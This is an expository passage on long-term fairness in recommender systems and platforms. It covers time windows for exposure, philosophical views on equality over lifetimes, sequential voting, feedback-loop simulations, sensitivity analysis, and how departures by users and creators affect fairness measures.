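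A platform can meet this objection by guaranteeing a minimum in every short window and evening out the rest over a longer one. Suppose 100 drivers share $200,000 of income a month. Guaranteeing each driver $1,200 uses $120,000 and leaves $80,000 for correcting earlier imbalances. Those corrections take longer if the minimum is higher. In a slow month when rides bring in only $100,000, the platform would have to lower the minimum or pay the difference.

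A later placement cannot always make up for a missed one. Patro and colleagues point out that breaking news is relevant only briefly, that job candidates need to be visible before employers fill the vacancy, and that restaurants get more orders from recommendations at peak hours. Two restaurants might each get 100 views a day, the first at noon, when one viewer in ten orders, and the second in mid-afternoon, when one in a hundred does. Their exposure would be equal, but the first would get ten orders and the second would get one.

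For restaurants, the remedy is to weight views by their value at that hour, or to swap the time slots from day to day. A particular job vacancy doesn't come back, so the platform can't even things out later, but it can give two equally suitable candidates the same chance by choosing at random which one to list first. Like the random rankings of Singh and Joachims, this makes fairness possible at a single step, but only in the candidates' chances before the random choice, since one of them still ends up lower on the list.

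Early exposure is also worth more than late exposure where the feedback loop compounds popularity, and Patro and colleagues add that users tend to copy earlier users' choices. If each view at launch led to an audience that grew by 5 percent a week, it would take about 265 views after 20 weeks to make up for 100 lost at launch. In principle, the platform could provide those extra views. But Patro and colleagues say that nobody has shown that continuous rebalancing overcomes this head start in practice, and that early evidence suggests it does not.

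Finally, people may leave before the platform compensates them. If 5 percent of providers leave each month, only 54 percent are still there after a year, so a promise to make up $100 in a year is worth $54 on average. The platform could pay $185 to each person who stays, which would cover the group's total shortfall, but those who left would still be $100 short. Sühr and colleagues think that poorly paid drivers are likely to switch to another company, in which case the drivers owed the most would be the least likely to be repaid. A platform that owes someone money can pay it when they leave, but it has to make up lost exposure before then.

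### Whole lives, moments and stages

Philosophers face the same choice when they ask whether equality concerns people's whole lives or parts of them. The usual answer was whole lives until Dennis McKerlie questioned it in "Equality and Time" (1989). *Equality of when?* (Galanis and Veneziani, 2017) compares the three main positions. Whole-life equality requires people to have the same total from birth to death. Equality at the same moment compares people who are alive together, whatever their ages. Equality between corresponding stages compares one person's youth with another's, and one person's old age with another's.

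An example shows how the three differ. Ann is young in period 1 and old in period 2, while Ben is young in period 2 and old in period 3. The numbers are their welfare levels.

| Plan | Ann: young, old | Ben: young, old | Whole lives | Same moment (period 2) | Corresponding stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 | Equal (10 and 10) | Unequal (2 and 8) | Equal |
| 2 | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | Equal (10 and 10) | Equal (2 and 2) | Unequal |
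| 3 | 8, 5 | 5, 2 | Unequal (13 and 7) | Equal (5 and 5) | Unequal |

Plan 1 resembles a music service that promotes every artist heavily in the first year. Newcomers are always ahead of established artists, but everyone gets the same treatment at the same point in a career. McKerlie makes a similar point in *Justice and the Elderly* about mandatory retirement, which creates no inequality between whole lives if everyone benefits from it when young and faces the same retirement age later. This defence fails if the policy changes halfway, because some people will then have been disadvantaged without having benefited.

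The standard objection to whole-life equality is that it permits people to swap places. Galanis and Veneziani illustrate it with lives divided into four periods:

| Plan | Person A | Person B | Gap between totals | Sum of the gaps at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady equality | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped places | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Lasting inequality | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 40 | 40 |

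Swapping places is as good as steady equality when judged by totals alone, but as bad as one person having everything for life when judged moment by moment. Many people would place it somewhere in between. Galanis and Veneziani report that the philosopher Larry Temkin, in *Inequality* (1993), concluded from such cases that each view is plausible in some situations and implausible in others. This is a reason for a platform to calculate both columns, which together distinguish all three plans.

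Requiring equality at the same moment also raises the problem of deciding how long a moment lasts. Galanis and Veneziani cite the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure, who notes that recording inequality every ten years can lead to a very different conclusion from recording it every twenty. They also show that the principle can favour a disaster, such as an explosion that left everyone with nothing from then on, because it would make contemporaries equal even if earlier generations had lived well.

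Galanis and Veneziani defend equality between corresponding stages as an account of what an equal society would look like, not as a measure of how bad an existing inequality is. If everyone's life follows the same pattern, nobody has been treated differently from anybody else. In their model, equality between stages also guarantees equality between whole lives. Critics object that under plan 1 every old person lives badly beside well-off young people. Galanis and Veneziani reply that this seems wrong because old age is miserable, which a minimum level for every stage would prevent, and that requiring such a minimum is a separate demand from equality.

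### Prudence, priority and other replies

The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed a different test for dividing resources between age groups. As McKerlie explains it, a fair division is the one that a prudent person who didn't know their own age would choose when spreading the same resources over a single life. For a platform, the test would be how a provider would spread a year's exposure over twelve months. An ice-cream seller would want most of it in summer, while a provider with rent to pay and no savings would want some every month.

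McKerlie objects to Daniels that a prudent person seeks the best life overall, and so puts resources where they achieve the most. A very ill old person could then get little help, because it would be expensive and bring little benefit. The same reasoning could leave a provider with almost no exposure in months when few viewers buy. Critics of Daniels therefore apply a standard of fairness directly to each stage of life, such as a minimum, or extra weight for those who are badly off at the time. McKerlie accepts that claims based on whole lives will often be stronger than claims based on a single stage, but not always.

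Some replies to McKerlie's 1989 article gave up equality as the goal. Kappel (1997) argues that if inequality at a given moment troubles people, the best explanation is that helping the worse off has greater moral value. In *Priority and Time*, McKerlie (1997) develops such a view for particular times in life. A benefit counts for more if the person is badly off when it arrives, so we don't need to decide whether to compare people at the same moment or at the same stage of life. On a platform, this would mean helping providers in their worst months, even if they did well last year. But giving priority to the badly off still requires choosing a period, because someone can have a terrible week in a good month.

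In *Non-Egalitarianism*, Michael Huemer drew the more radical conclusion that equality has no value in itself. The three plans in the last table illustrate his argument. If it makes no difference how a person's welfare is spread over time, swapping places is as good as steady equality. If the value of each period depends only on what happens in it, and not on which person is ahead, and the value of the whole is the sum of its periods, swapping places is also as good as lasting inequality. Lasting inequality is then as good as steady equality. Defenders of whole-life equality can reject the assumption that each period has its own separate value, because for them whether a gap matters depends on whether a later one reverses it. Those who care about particular periods can reply that the spread of welfare over time does matter.

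Bidadanure has suggested that the two sides are concerned with different kinds of equality. In this view, goods should be distributed equally over whole lives, while people should treat one another as equals at every moment. Cass (2023), in *Relational and Distributive Equality*, finds the suggestion insightful but not entirely right. It does explain why some complaints are valid before the year's results are added up. If a platform ranks people lower because of their race, compensating them next month doesn't undo the insult.

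Research on platforms seems to have developed apart from this debate. Chakraborty and colleagues took their ideas from computer scheduling, while Sühr and colleagues drew on the economics of inequality and earlier work on rankings. Neither paper mentions the debate, but Gohar and colleagues refer to another survey that connects fairness in machine learning with moral and political philosophy.

The philosophers' arguments also need adapting, because a career on a platform is only part of a life. Even a driver's total pay from the platform over ten years leaves out savings, other jobs and what happened before. A platform that evens out its own payments may make whole lives less equal, for instance by giving less work to a poor driver who did well last month. Since it rarely knows enough to correct for that, it can usually promise only fairness in what it distributes itself.

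### Taking turns in a series of votes

A closely related problem arises in voting theory. If three of five friends prefer Italian food and two prefer Thai, and they hold a majority vote every week, they will always eat Italian. Each vote is fair by the usual standard, but two people never get their way. In *Perpetual Voting* (2020), Martin Lackner studied rules that take earlier decisions into account, so that a minority can have proportional influence over time.

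Such a rule can work with credits. Each person receives one credit a week. The side with more credits chooses and then gives up five of them.

| Week | Italian side's credits | Thai side's credits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Italian |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | Thai |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | Italian |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | Thai |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Italian |

In week 6 the credits are back at 3 and 2, and the cycle starts again. The Italian side gets three of every five choices and the Thai side two, in proportion to their numbers. Unused credits raise a person's priority, as the growing claims of Chakraborty's drivers do. Lackner also considers "dry spells", runs of decisions in which a voter never gets a preferred result, and asks whether a rule limits their length. Such a limit would supplement the proportional total with the deadline that Chakraborty and colleagues left open.

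Later work extends the idea to groups that form and dissolve. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2024), by Chandak, Goel and Peters, requires that if a group with 40 percent of the voters agrees in every round, its members approve of at least 40 percent of the decisions. A stronger version covers groups that agree only in some rounds. Counting decisions works best if they are about equally important, because a minority could otherwise get its share by winning only the trivial votes, like the restaurant that gets its views in mid-afternoon.

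### Fixing a window in practice

A platform can narrow the choice of period by asking whether people can save what it distributes. Drivers can save money, so a monthly or quarterly total may be reasonable if there is also a minimum for each week or month. Attention to a news story is worthless a few days later, so the window has to be as short as the time the story stays current. For a job vacancy, the window may be a single ranking in which candidates have equal chances. Where early exposure builds an audience, new providers need their share of exposure near the start, even if the platform uses a longer window for everyone else.

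The window should also be short compared with the time that people stay. If a fixed share of providers leaves each month, the share still present falls as follows:

| Leave each month | Present after 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 94% | 78% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 54% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 7% |

If 20 percent of providers leave each month, almost none of those present at the start will still be there when a yearly total evens out. Averages can also hide differences between groups, since new providers may leave much sooner than established ones. The two sides of a platform may need different periods too. Sühr and colleagues observe that the drivers remain much the same over a long period, while many passengers never return. A month may therefore be a suitable period for judging whether drivers' income is fair, but passengers need fair waiting times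 on each ride.

It also matters whether the person who lost out is the one who later gains. Suppose a platform shows one woman's songs too rarely in spring and another woman's songs too often in autumn. The total for women is then correct, but the first artist has still had too little exposure and the second has had too much. That may be acceptable if the aim is for listeners to hear as many women as men over the year. If the aim is to make up for the exposure an artist lost, the platform has to track exposure for each artist. It should track this by provider rather than by listing, because Patro and colleagues warn that sellers can otherwise upload copies of an item and collect a share of exposure for each.

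## Simulating repeated recommendation to test whether fairness in each round lasts

To test whether a ranking method will be fair over the period a platform has chosen, researchers simulate the feedback loop on a computer, with a simple program in place of the users. Old records can't show this, because a different method would have shown different items and attracted different clicks. A live trial could, but it would take as long as the period itself and would harm providers if the method turned out to be unfair.

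Tests of fairness over repeated rounds are still rare. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, looked for studies that tested a remedy for bias in live trials or over several rounds of retraining. They screened 347 papers and kept 24. They also cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline, without updating the model.

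### From lending to recommendation

In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues argued for simulation as a main tool for studying long-term fairness. By simulating many steps, they extended earlier work on bank loans, college admissions and the allocation of attention. Their software, ML-fairness-gym, was used to produce the lending example of Simpson's paradox. In that example, a bank sets a credit score threshold for approving loans. Borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default, and the bank uses the new scores for its next decisions.

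Google gives two reasons why fixed test data can mislead in such cases. The data may be incomplete, since a bank knows whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the people it rejected would have. The bank's decisions also change the data it will see later. Recommenders have the same problems, since they get no clicks on items they never show, and their recommendations affect the data they collect later through the feedback loop.

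### The procedure

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, set out a version of the loop for recommenders. With a fairness method and the two kinds of measure added, it runs as follows:

1. Start with real data, such as MovieLens 1M, which has about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. Keep a random fifth of it for testing.
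2. Train a base recommender on the rest and produce a list for every user.
3. Apply the fairness method, which reorders each list or picks a shorter one from it.
4. Draw each user's clicks from a stated rule, for example one in which the chance of a click falls with rank.
5. Record every item's exposure in this round and add it to a running total. Calculate the fairness measure once from the round and once from the totals.
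6. Add the clicks to the users' records, retrain the recommender and start the next round.

The whole loop needs to be run several times because the clicks are random, and it needs to be run without the fairness method for comparison. It also helps to try more than one base recommender, since the loop's effects can depend on which one is used. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, a 2025 paper on online shopping, found that the loop concentrated purchases on fewer items under most recommenders but made customers more alike under only some of them.

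Mansoury and colleagues simulated 20 rounds with three recommenders, and the average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three. Women made up 28 percent of the users, and the mix of genres in their records moved further from its starting point than the mix in men's records did. The women's mix also moved closer to the initial average for all users, which men's ratings dominated. Users' tastes did not change, but a recommender uses only their records.

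### Fair in each round but not in total

Mansoury and Mobasher ran this loop on MovieLens 1M to test whether a method that spreads exposure evenly in each round also does so over 600 rounds. In every round, matrix factorisation produced a list of 40 films for each user, and a second program chose the final ten. The chance of a click was e^(−0.5 × rank), which is 61 percent for the first film, 37 percent for the second and 0.7 percent for the tenth.

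The second program, Discrepancy Minimization, gives each film a target number of places. It then looks for the set of lists that comes closest to the targets while keeping the films relevant. The per-round target divides the available places equally among all films that appear in the long lists:

target = number of users × 10 / number of different films in the long lists, rounded down.

With 6,040 users and ten places each, there are 60,400 places, so if the long lists contain 2,000 different films, each film's target is 30. If every film met its target in every round, the totals across rounds would also be equal. But the program can't always meet the targets, because some films are relevant to few users. Films outside the long lists have no target. The program also keeps no record of earlier rounds, so a film can miss its target in the same direction repeatedly.

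The history-aware version divides the per-round target by the film's exposure so far and again rounds down, so films that have had more exposure should get fewer places.

Mansoury and Mobasher measured equality of exposure as 1 minus the Gini index, so 1 means every film got the same exposure. They calculated it for each round and for the running totals. The history-aware version was only slightly more equal than the per-round version in single rounds, but clearly more equal in the totals. It also showed more of the catalogue at least once. Plain matrix factorisation ranked films slightly more accurately than either version.

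There is a problem with the history-aware formula as printed, which shows up when the per-round target is 30:

| Exposure accumulated so far | Target for the next round |
|---|---|
| 0 | Undefined (division by zero) |
| 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 31 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0 |

Once a film's accumulated exposure exceeds its per-round share, its target rounds down to zero and stays there. With the logarithmic weights, ten places are worth 4.54 units of exposure, so 2,000 films would collect an average of 13.7 units per round. The average film would pass 30 units in the third of the 600 rounds. After that, the formula gives the same target to a film with slightly too much exposure and one with a hundred times as much. It can still favour films with very little exposure, which may explain the improvement. Alternatively, the program may have used a different formula from the one in the paper.

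Subtracting the places a film has received from its share would avoid the problem. If a film's share over 100 rounds was 3,000 places and it had received 2,950, it would be due 50 places on top of the 30 for the next round. With the same share, a film that had received 3,100 places would be 100 over, and one that had received 30,000 would be 27,000 over.

The finding on accuracy is weaker than it looks because the simulated users click according to rank alone. A film nobody would enjoy gets as many clicks in first place as a favourite would. These clicks then enter the data that Mansoury and Mobasher split into training and test sets. Over time, the accuracy score depends more on how well the recommender predicts clicks on its own earlier lists.

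### Remedies that last from step to step

*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that existing remedies can keep working under feedback. The study simulated 50 steps with eight personalised algorithms on four datasets about films, music and shopping. At each step, every user received 30 recommendations, picked one uniformly at random, and rated it about 4 out of 5.

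The study tested two ways of re-ranking the lists. xQuAD promotes less popular items, defined as those outside the smallest set of items that accounts for 80 percent of interactions. Calibration matches the mix of popular and unpopular items in a user's list to the mix in that user's history. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly either method overrides the original ranking.

On MovieLens 1M, both methods reduced the popularity of the recommended items throughout the 50 steps, although only weights of 0.6 or 0.8 made a notable difference. They had much less effect on Epinions, a shopping dataset with few interactions per item. Holzleitner and colleagues also measured whether the system was equally good at finding popular and less popular items that users liked. On Epinions, one matrix factorisation method became less fair by this measure over time, and re-ranking its lists had little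 effect even at high weights.

They compared the results with random recommendation to distinguish a feedback effect from ordinary growth in the data. Epinions has about as many users as items, so random recommendation would add roughly one rating per item at each step. The recommended items gained popularity much faster than that.

The two simulations are compatible because they test different things. Holzleitner and colleagues showed that a remedy's effect on the current lists can persist from step to step. Mansoury and Mobasher added up each film's exposure and found that a remedy that works well in every round could still leave the totals unequal. A method could pass the first test and fail the second by always promoting the same few unpopular items. To rule this out, Holzleitner and colleagues' 2026 study would also need running totals for each item.

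The click rules differ too. When users are equally likely to choose any of 30 items, re-ranking affects later data only if it changes which items make the list. Under Mansoury and Mobasher's rule, the top three places account for 78 percent of expected clicks, so the order of the list also has a large effect on later data.

### Unequal quality for groups of users

Repeated updating can also affect fairness to users. In *Ensuring User-side Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, Yoo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) replayed real ratings in the order people gave them, rather than using simulated clicks. The ratings came from MovieLens, where men outnumber women, and the clothing retailer ModCloth, where customers in the "Small" group outnumber those in the "Large" group. After training a model on the earlier ratings, they divided the later ones into seven periods and updated the model as each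 period's data arrived. They measured the gap between groups as the quality of recommendations for the larger group minus the quality for the smaller one.

Updating the model improved recommendations on average but did not close the gap. Models retrained from scratch on all data so far tended to have larger gaps than a model that was never updated. Fine-tuning, which continues training on only the newest data, tended to produce smaller gaps than no updating, but these gaps were still substantial and sometimes grew over time.

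The remedy, called FADE, fine-tunes the model to minimise a quantity that includes a penalty for the gap between the two groups. Penalising the gap directly is difficult because training works by making small adjustments and checking whether the result improves, whereas measures of ranking quality change only when two items swap places. Yoo and colleagues therefore replaced the ranking with probabilities. For each item a user chose, they sampled a few the user had not chosen and calculated the probability that the model would rank the chosen one first. The penalty depends on the difference between the two groups' average probabilities, which changes smoothly as the model changes.

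FADE reduced the gap by an average of 48.91 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while overall quality fell by 2.44 percent. Quality rose by 2.06 percent for the disadvantaged group and fell by 3.37 percent for the advantaged group, so the gap narrowed more because the advantaged group's lists got worse than because the disadvantaged group's lists improved. Adding the same penalty to full retraining reduced the gap by 47.60 percent and lowered quality by only about 0.5 percent, but full retraining takes more computing time. Yoo and colleagues recommend fine-tuning until quality starts to drop, then retraining from scratch and repeating the process.

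These results describe instantaneous gaps, because Yoo and colleagues averaged the size of the gap over the updates and did not calculate a cumulative measure. The experiment also replays old ratings, so the same people rate the same films in the next period whatever the updated model recommends. It can therefore show how a model changes as real data arrive, but not how its recommendations would have changed the data.

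### How the click rule can decide the outcome

Simulated clicks supply the user responses missing from the feedback loop, but the main objection to these studies is that the researcher's assumptions about users can determine the result. In a simple example, songs A and B compete for 1,000 listeners per round, each of whom clicks on one song. Listeners prefer B, which has an appeal of 0.6 against 0.4 for A. The platform ranks the songs by past clicks, and A starts ahead, with 110 clicks to B's 100. A listener's chance of choosing a song is proportional to its appeal times e^(α × rank), where a more negative α means that listeners depend more on rank.

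| α | Expected clicks in round 1, A / B | First from round 2 | Exposure after 10 rounds, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 474 / 526 | B | 6.7 / 9.6 |
| −0.5 | 524 / 476 | A | 10.0 / 6.3 |

When α is −0.3, the better song overtakes the worse one after one round, but when α is −0.5, the worse song stays ahead permanently. Both values look reasonable, and changing only α reverses the outcome at about −0.41. Mansoury and colleagues leave other click rules, such as always choosing the first item or choosing at random, to future work.

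The choice of measure can also decide the outcome. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce a simulation of whether recommenders make users' behaviour more alike. The original study compared each user with the person whose tastes the algorithm judged most similar. Winecoff and colleagues at first used the person whose true tastes were most similar. This seemed just as reasonable and changed only one line of code among hundreds. Every recommender made users more alike than an ideal recommender would under the original comparison, but two standard recommenders made them less alike under the other. Reproducing the core results of this study and one other took months, even though both papers described their methods in detail.

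The number of rounds is another assumption, since a round is not a unit of time. What matters is how much simulated data it adds. If each user clicks once per round, the shares at the end are as follows:

| Simulation | Real ratings at the start | Rounds | Simulated share of the data at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansoury and colleagues, MovieLens 1M | 1,000,209 | 20 | 11% |
| Holzleitner and colleagues, MovieLens 1M | 571,531 | 50 | 34% |
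| Holzleitner and colleagues, Epinions | 300,017 | 50 | 59% |
| Mansoury and Mobasher, MovieLens 1M | 1,000,209 | 600 | 78% |

In the last row, the recommender eventually learns mostly from clicks generated by the click rule. A long simulation gives the feedback loop time to affect the results, but it also makes them depend more on the assumptions about users.

Defenders of simulation reply that it need not copy reality to be informative. Winecoff and colleagues compare it to a laboratory experiment and give the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which barely resembles a real city but showed that a single preference about neighbours is enough to divide a city. In the same way, Mansoury and Mobasher's simulation supports the claim that evening out exposure in each round can fail to even out total exposure, but it does not show how large the difference would be on a streaming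 service. VentureBeat's *Google's ML-fairness-gym lets researchers study the long-term effects of AI's decisions* reports that the tool's developers warn that the policy that does best in a simulation won't necessarily do best in the real world.

### Finding out which assumptions matter

Sensitivity analysis partly answers the objection. The analyst runs the simulation under many sets of assumptions and checks which assumptions change the result. *FairSense* automates this for software that makes decisions about people. Developers list the possible values of each setting, including settings they control, such as the type of model, and settings they don't, such as how people react. For each combination, the program repeats the simulation until the estimated average is precise enough. It then fits a regression to estimate how much of the variation in long-term unfairness each setting and each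 pair of settings accounts for.

She, Biswas and colleagues, who developed the method, applied it to three cases, none of them a recommender:

| Case | Most influential setting | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | The lender's decision rule | 77% |
| Scores for the risk of opioid misuse | The type of model | 97% |
| Predictive policing | The share of incidents that police discover outside predicted hotspots | 69% |

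In each case, only a few settings had much effect. The analysis doesn't need every combination of settings. For the loans, running 135 of the 768 combinations gave almost the same ranking of settings and took 24 minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

In the loan simulation, the gap in approval rates grew less when the bank maximised profit than when it approved equal shares of each group's creditworthy applicants. This result needs careful reading because the analysis scored each rule by the gap's largest rise above its starting level, so a rule that starts with a wide gap can score well even if its gap is always wider than the other rule's. The second rule is also meant to equalise approval rates only among creditworthy applicants, not among all applicants.

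For a recommender, the settings to vary would include the click rule, the length of the lists and the time between updates. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) adds another useful setting, the adoption rate, which is the probability that an active user follows the recommender when choosing an item. If a method's cumulative gap stays small at every adoption rate and under several click rules, the objection is much weaker. If the gap depends on one setting, the platform knows to measure that setting before relying on the method.

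Sensitivity analysis cannot show which assumptions are true. In the example of the two songs, it could locate the reversal at α = −0.41, but only data on real listeners could show which side of that value they fall on. The result also depends on the range tested. An analyst who varied α only from −0.5 to −0.8 would see song A in front every time and might conclude that α doesn't matter. A straight-line regression can also make a sudden reversal look like a gradual trend.

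The analysis also can't show the effect of anything the simulation leaves out. If nobody in the simulation can leave the platform, changing the settings won't show what happens when people do. That requires a model in which group sizes can change. Similarly, a rule under which clicks fall steadily with rank can't represent the uneven attention that Kang and colleagues found on carousels.

Platforms can reduce some of this uncertainty by estimating the click rule from experiments that swap items between positions. The accuracy of the whole simulation is harder to check. *FairSense* does not compare its results with real outcomes, and notes that a full comparison would require running a system on real people under every configuration, including harmful configurations. It instead compares its findings with earlier mathematical models, which is weaker evidence because those models may share the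 same assumptions. Live trials of recommenders could provide a better test, but Stoecker and colleagues found that such trials mostly measure performance, such as click rate, and seldom measure fairness.

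## Accounting for people who join, leave or gain connections

When the people who do badly leave a platform, group averages can improve without anyone being treated better. Suppose a marketplace has 100 sellers in group A, who each earn $80 a month, and 100 in group B, of whom 50 earn $100 and 50 earn $20. Group B's average is $60, so A is $20 ahead. The 50 low earners then leave, which raises group B's average to $100 and puts B $20 ahead. The gaps over the two months add up to zero, even though half of group B has left and the remaining sellers earn the same as before.

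This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group only by the members who remain. It is a particular problem for recommenders because recommendations influence who stays, who joins and who gains followers.

### When poorly served users leave

De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform with 1,000 users, 495 in group 1 and 505 in group 2. They assume that 40 percent of group 1 and 50 percent of group 2 get a recommendation at each step. The others leave, and the same number of new users replace them. New users tend to resemble current ones, so the chance that a newcomer belongs to group 1 equals that group's current share of users.

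If group 1's share is x, its members who stay make up 0.4x of all users. A fraction 0.5 + 0.1x of all users leaves, and group 1 supplies a share x of the replacements. Its expected share at the next step is therefore

0.4x + x(0.5 + 0.1x) = 0.9x + 0.1x².

This is always lower than x unless group 1 has all the users or none. The expected numbers fall as follows:

| Step | Users, group 1 / group 2 | Recommendations per user, group 1 ÷ group 2 | Total recommendations, group 1 / group 2 |
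|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495 / 505 | 0.8 | 198 / 253 |
| 10 | 263 / 737 | 0.8 | 105 / 369 |
| 20 | 112 / 888 | 0.8 | 45 / 444 |
| 30 | 43 / 957 | 0.8 | 17 / 479 |

The demographic parity ratio per user and its running average both stay at 0.8 throughout. An analyst who looked only at that ratio would see a moderate, stable inequality and miss that group 1 was disappearing.

Group 1 shrinks because of the 10-point difference in service combined with the way the platform attracts newcomers. The slightly unequal start has little effect, since group 1 would also shrink if it started with 500 users. If half of all newcomers came from group 1 regardless of the current mix of users, its share would settle at about 45 percent.

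*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that departure rates differ like this in practice. It analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform and found that users who preferred niche music left at a disproportionately high rate. Departures were closely correlated with how well the recommendations matched people's preferences, though niche listeners may also have had other reasons to leave, such as gaps in the catalogue.

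The paper also models how such a difference could arise. The recommender guesses from a visitor's features whether they prefer popular or niche items, and people visit more often after a correct guess and less after a wrong one. Since the recommender learns from whoever visits, its guesses increasingly suit the larger class. Shashidhar and colleagues proved that the two classes cannot both disappear, but that the niche class can if the majority's share of users is above a threshold. This threshold is lower when the two classes look more alike to the recommender.

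### Creators who leave for lack of exposure

In a second example from De Pasquale and colleagues, three creators serve three groups of users. The table shows how relevant each creator is to each group.

| User group | Users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each user gets one recommendation. A creator with 10% of all exposure has a 50% chance of staying. That chance rises to 95% with 13% of exposure and falls to 5% with 7%.

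Recommending the most relevant creator to everyone gives creator 1 an exposure of 200/210 and creator 2 only 10/210, or 0.048. Creator 2 then has about a 0.5 percent chance of staying, and creator 3, with no exposure, is even less likely to stay. Once both have gone, the best remaining option for group 3 has a relevance of 0.2 instead of 0.9. Measuring exposure among the remaining creators would show no inequality, because only one is left.

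The platform could guarantee every creator a minimum share of exposure. Alternatively, it could guarantee a minimum level of opportunity, which De Pasquale and colleagues define as exposure divided by the creator's total relevance to all users. Total relevance is 182 for creator 1, 59 for creator 2 and 1 for creator 3. The two rules compare as follows when each is just strict enough to give creator 2 an exposure of 0.13:

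| Rule | Exposure of creators 1 / 2 / 3 | Immediate loss of relevance | Likely to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant creator | 95% / 5% / 0% | None | Creator 1 |
| Minimum exposure | 74% / 13% / 13% | 17.6% | All three |
| Minimum opportunity | 87% / 13% / 0.2% | 4.8% | Creators 1 and 2 |

Both rules protect group 3's later choices, but users lose more than three times as much under minimum exposure. Most of the extra loss comes from showing creator 3 to people who don't want that content.

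Minimum opportunity is not always the better rule. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that creator 3 might be the only source of a particular viewpoint, or might improve with support. Minimum opportunity also depends on accurate estimates of relevance. If the platform underestimated creator 2's relevance by half, the rule would guarantee an exposure of only 0.065, leaving creator 2 with about a 3 percent chance of staying. Minimum exposure would still protect creator 2.

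### When viewers and providers both respond

Losing providers can drive viewers away, which leaves less exposure for the providers who remain. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) models groups of viewers and providers whose sizes change. More satisfaction attracts viewers, and more exposure attracts providers. A larger group of providers also offers better content, because the platform has more to choose from.

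At each step, a group grows or shrinks part of the way towards the size that its current satisfaction or exposure can support. If a group has 100 providers but only enough exposure for 40, and it closes a tenth of the gap per step, it shrinks to 94 after one step.

Kiyohara and colleagues use this model to test a "myopic" policy, which always recommends the providers who best suit viewers at that moment. They divide a policy's loss of satisfaction, relative to the best fixed policy, into two main parts. "Policy regret" is the loss from not giving current viewers the best available match. "Population regret" is the loss from having a worse mix of viewers and providers than the best policy would have built up. The myopic policy avoids policy regret but makes recommendations without regard to population regret.

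For example, suppose one group of providers always gives viewers a satisfaction of 5, while another gives 3 now but would give 8 if it grew. The myopic policy never recommends the second group, so that group never grows. However, Kiyohara and colleagues proved that the myopic policy is best if satisfaction and exposure affect group sizes at constant rates and growth improves every provider group's content at the same constant rate.

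In a simulation with 20 viewer groups and 20 provider groups over 200 steps, the myopic policy lost providers and eventually satisfied viewers less than recommending provider groups at random. A "look-ahead" policy, which chooses recommendations based on the populations they are likely to produce, performed best. It ended with fewer providers than random recommendation but matched them to viewers better.

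The result differed when tastes were estimated from KuaiRec, a dataset of 1,411 viewers and 3,326 short videos. The myopic policy beat random recommendation, and a mixture of 60 percent look-ahead and 40 percent myopic did best. The rules for joining and leaving were still invented, so neither experiment shows how strongly real providers respond to exposure.

The paper counts only viewers' satisfaction as welfare, so spreading exposure across providers matters only as a way to keep viewers satisfied. A policy could therefore score well even if it drove out a group of providers, as long as viewers' satisfaction didn't fall.

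### Recommending connections

Unequal growth can happen even if nobody leaves. In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022) simulated the "People you may know" feature of a social network. Their network had 1,000 members, 65 percent in a majority group and 35 percent in a minority group. Minority members started with about 26 connections on average and majority members with about 34, or 30 percent more.

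The simulation ran for 2,500 steps, each of which worked as follows:

1. Select the members who are due to receive suggestions. Members with more connections get suggestions more often. The average wait is about 595 steps for someone with 34 connections and 658 for someone with 26.
2. Estimate how likely each of these members is to connect with everyone they don't yet know. The probability rises with the recipient's number of connections, the number of connections the two people share and their similarity.
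3. Suggest 20 people to each recipient, favouring likely connections and applying a fairness rule if there is one.
4. Add new connections according to the probabilities, with an adjustment for each person's place in the list.

Akpinar and colleagues tested two fairness rules. Exposure parity gives the average member of each group the same exposure in every list. Utility parity equalises exposure multiplied by the probability of connecting, so the average member of each group has the same chance of gaining a connection from a list.

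Without a fairness rule, the majority's lead in average connections grew from 30 to 60 percent over ten runs. The majority received 75.5 percent of exposure, or 66 percent more per member than the minority. Exposure parity reduced the majority's share to 66.3 percent, or 6 percent more per member. A cumulative measure of exposure would therefore show an almost fair platform. But the gap in connections kept growing, though more slowly, and minority members ended with an average of only 2.11 more connections than without the rule.

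Exposure parity failed partly because people were less likely to connect with the minority members they saw. Utility parity corrected for this. Under utility parity, 65.4 percent of the people who gained a connection by appearing in someone's list belonged to the majority, almost exactly its share of members.

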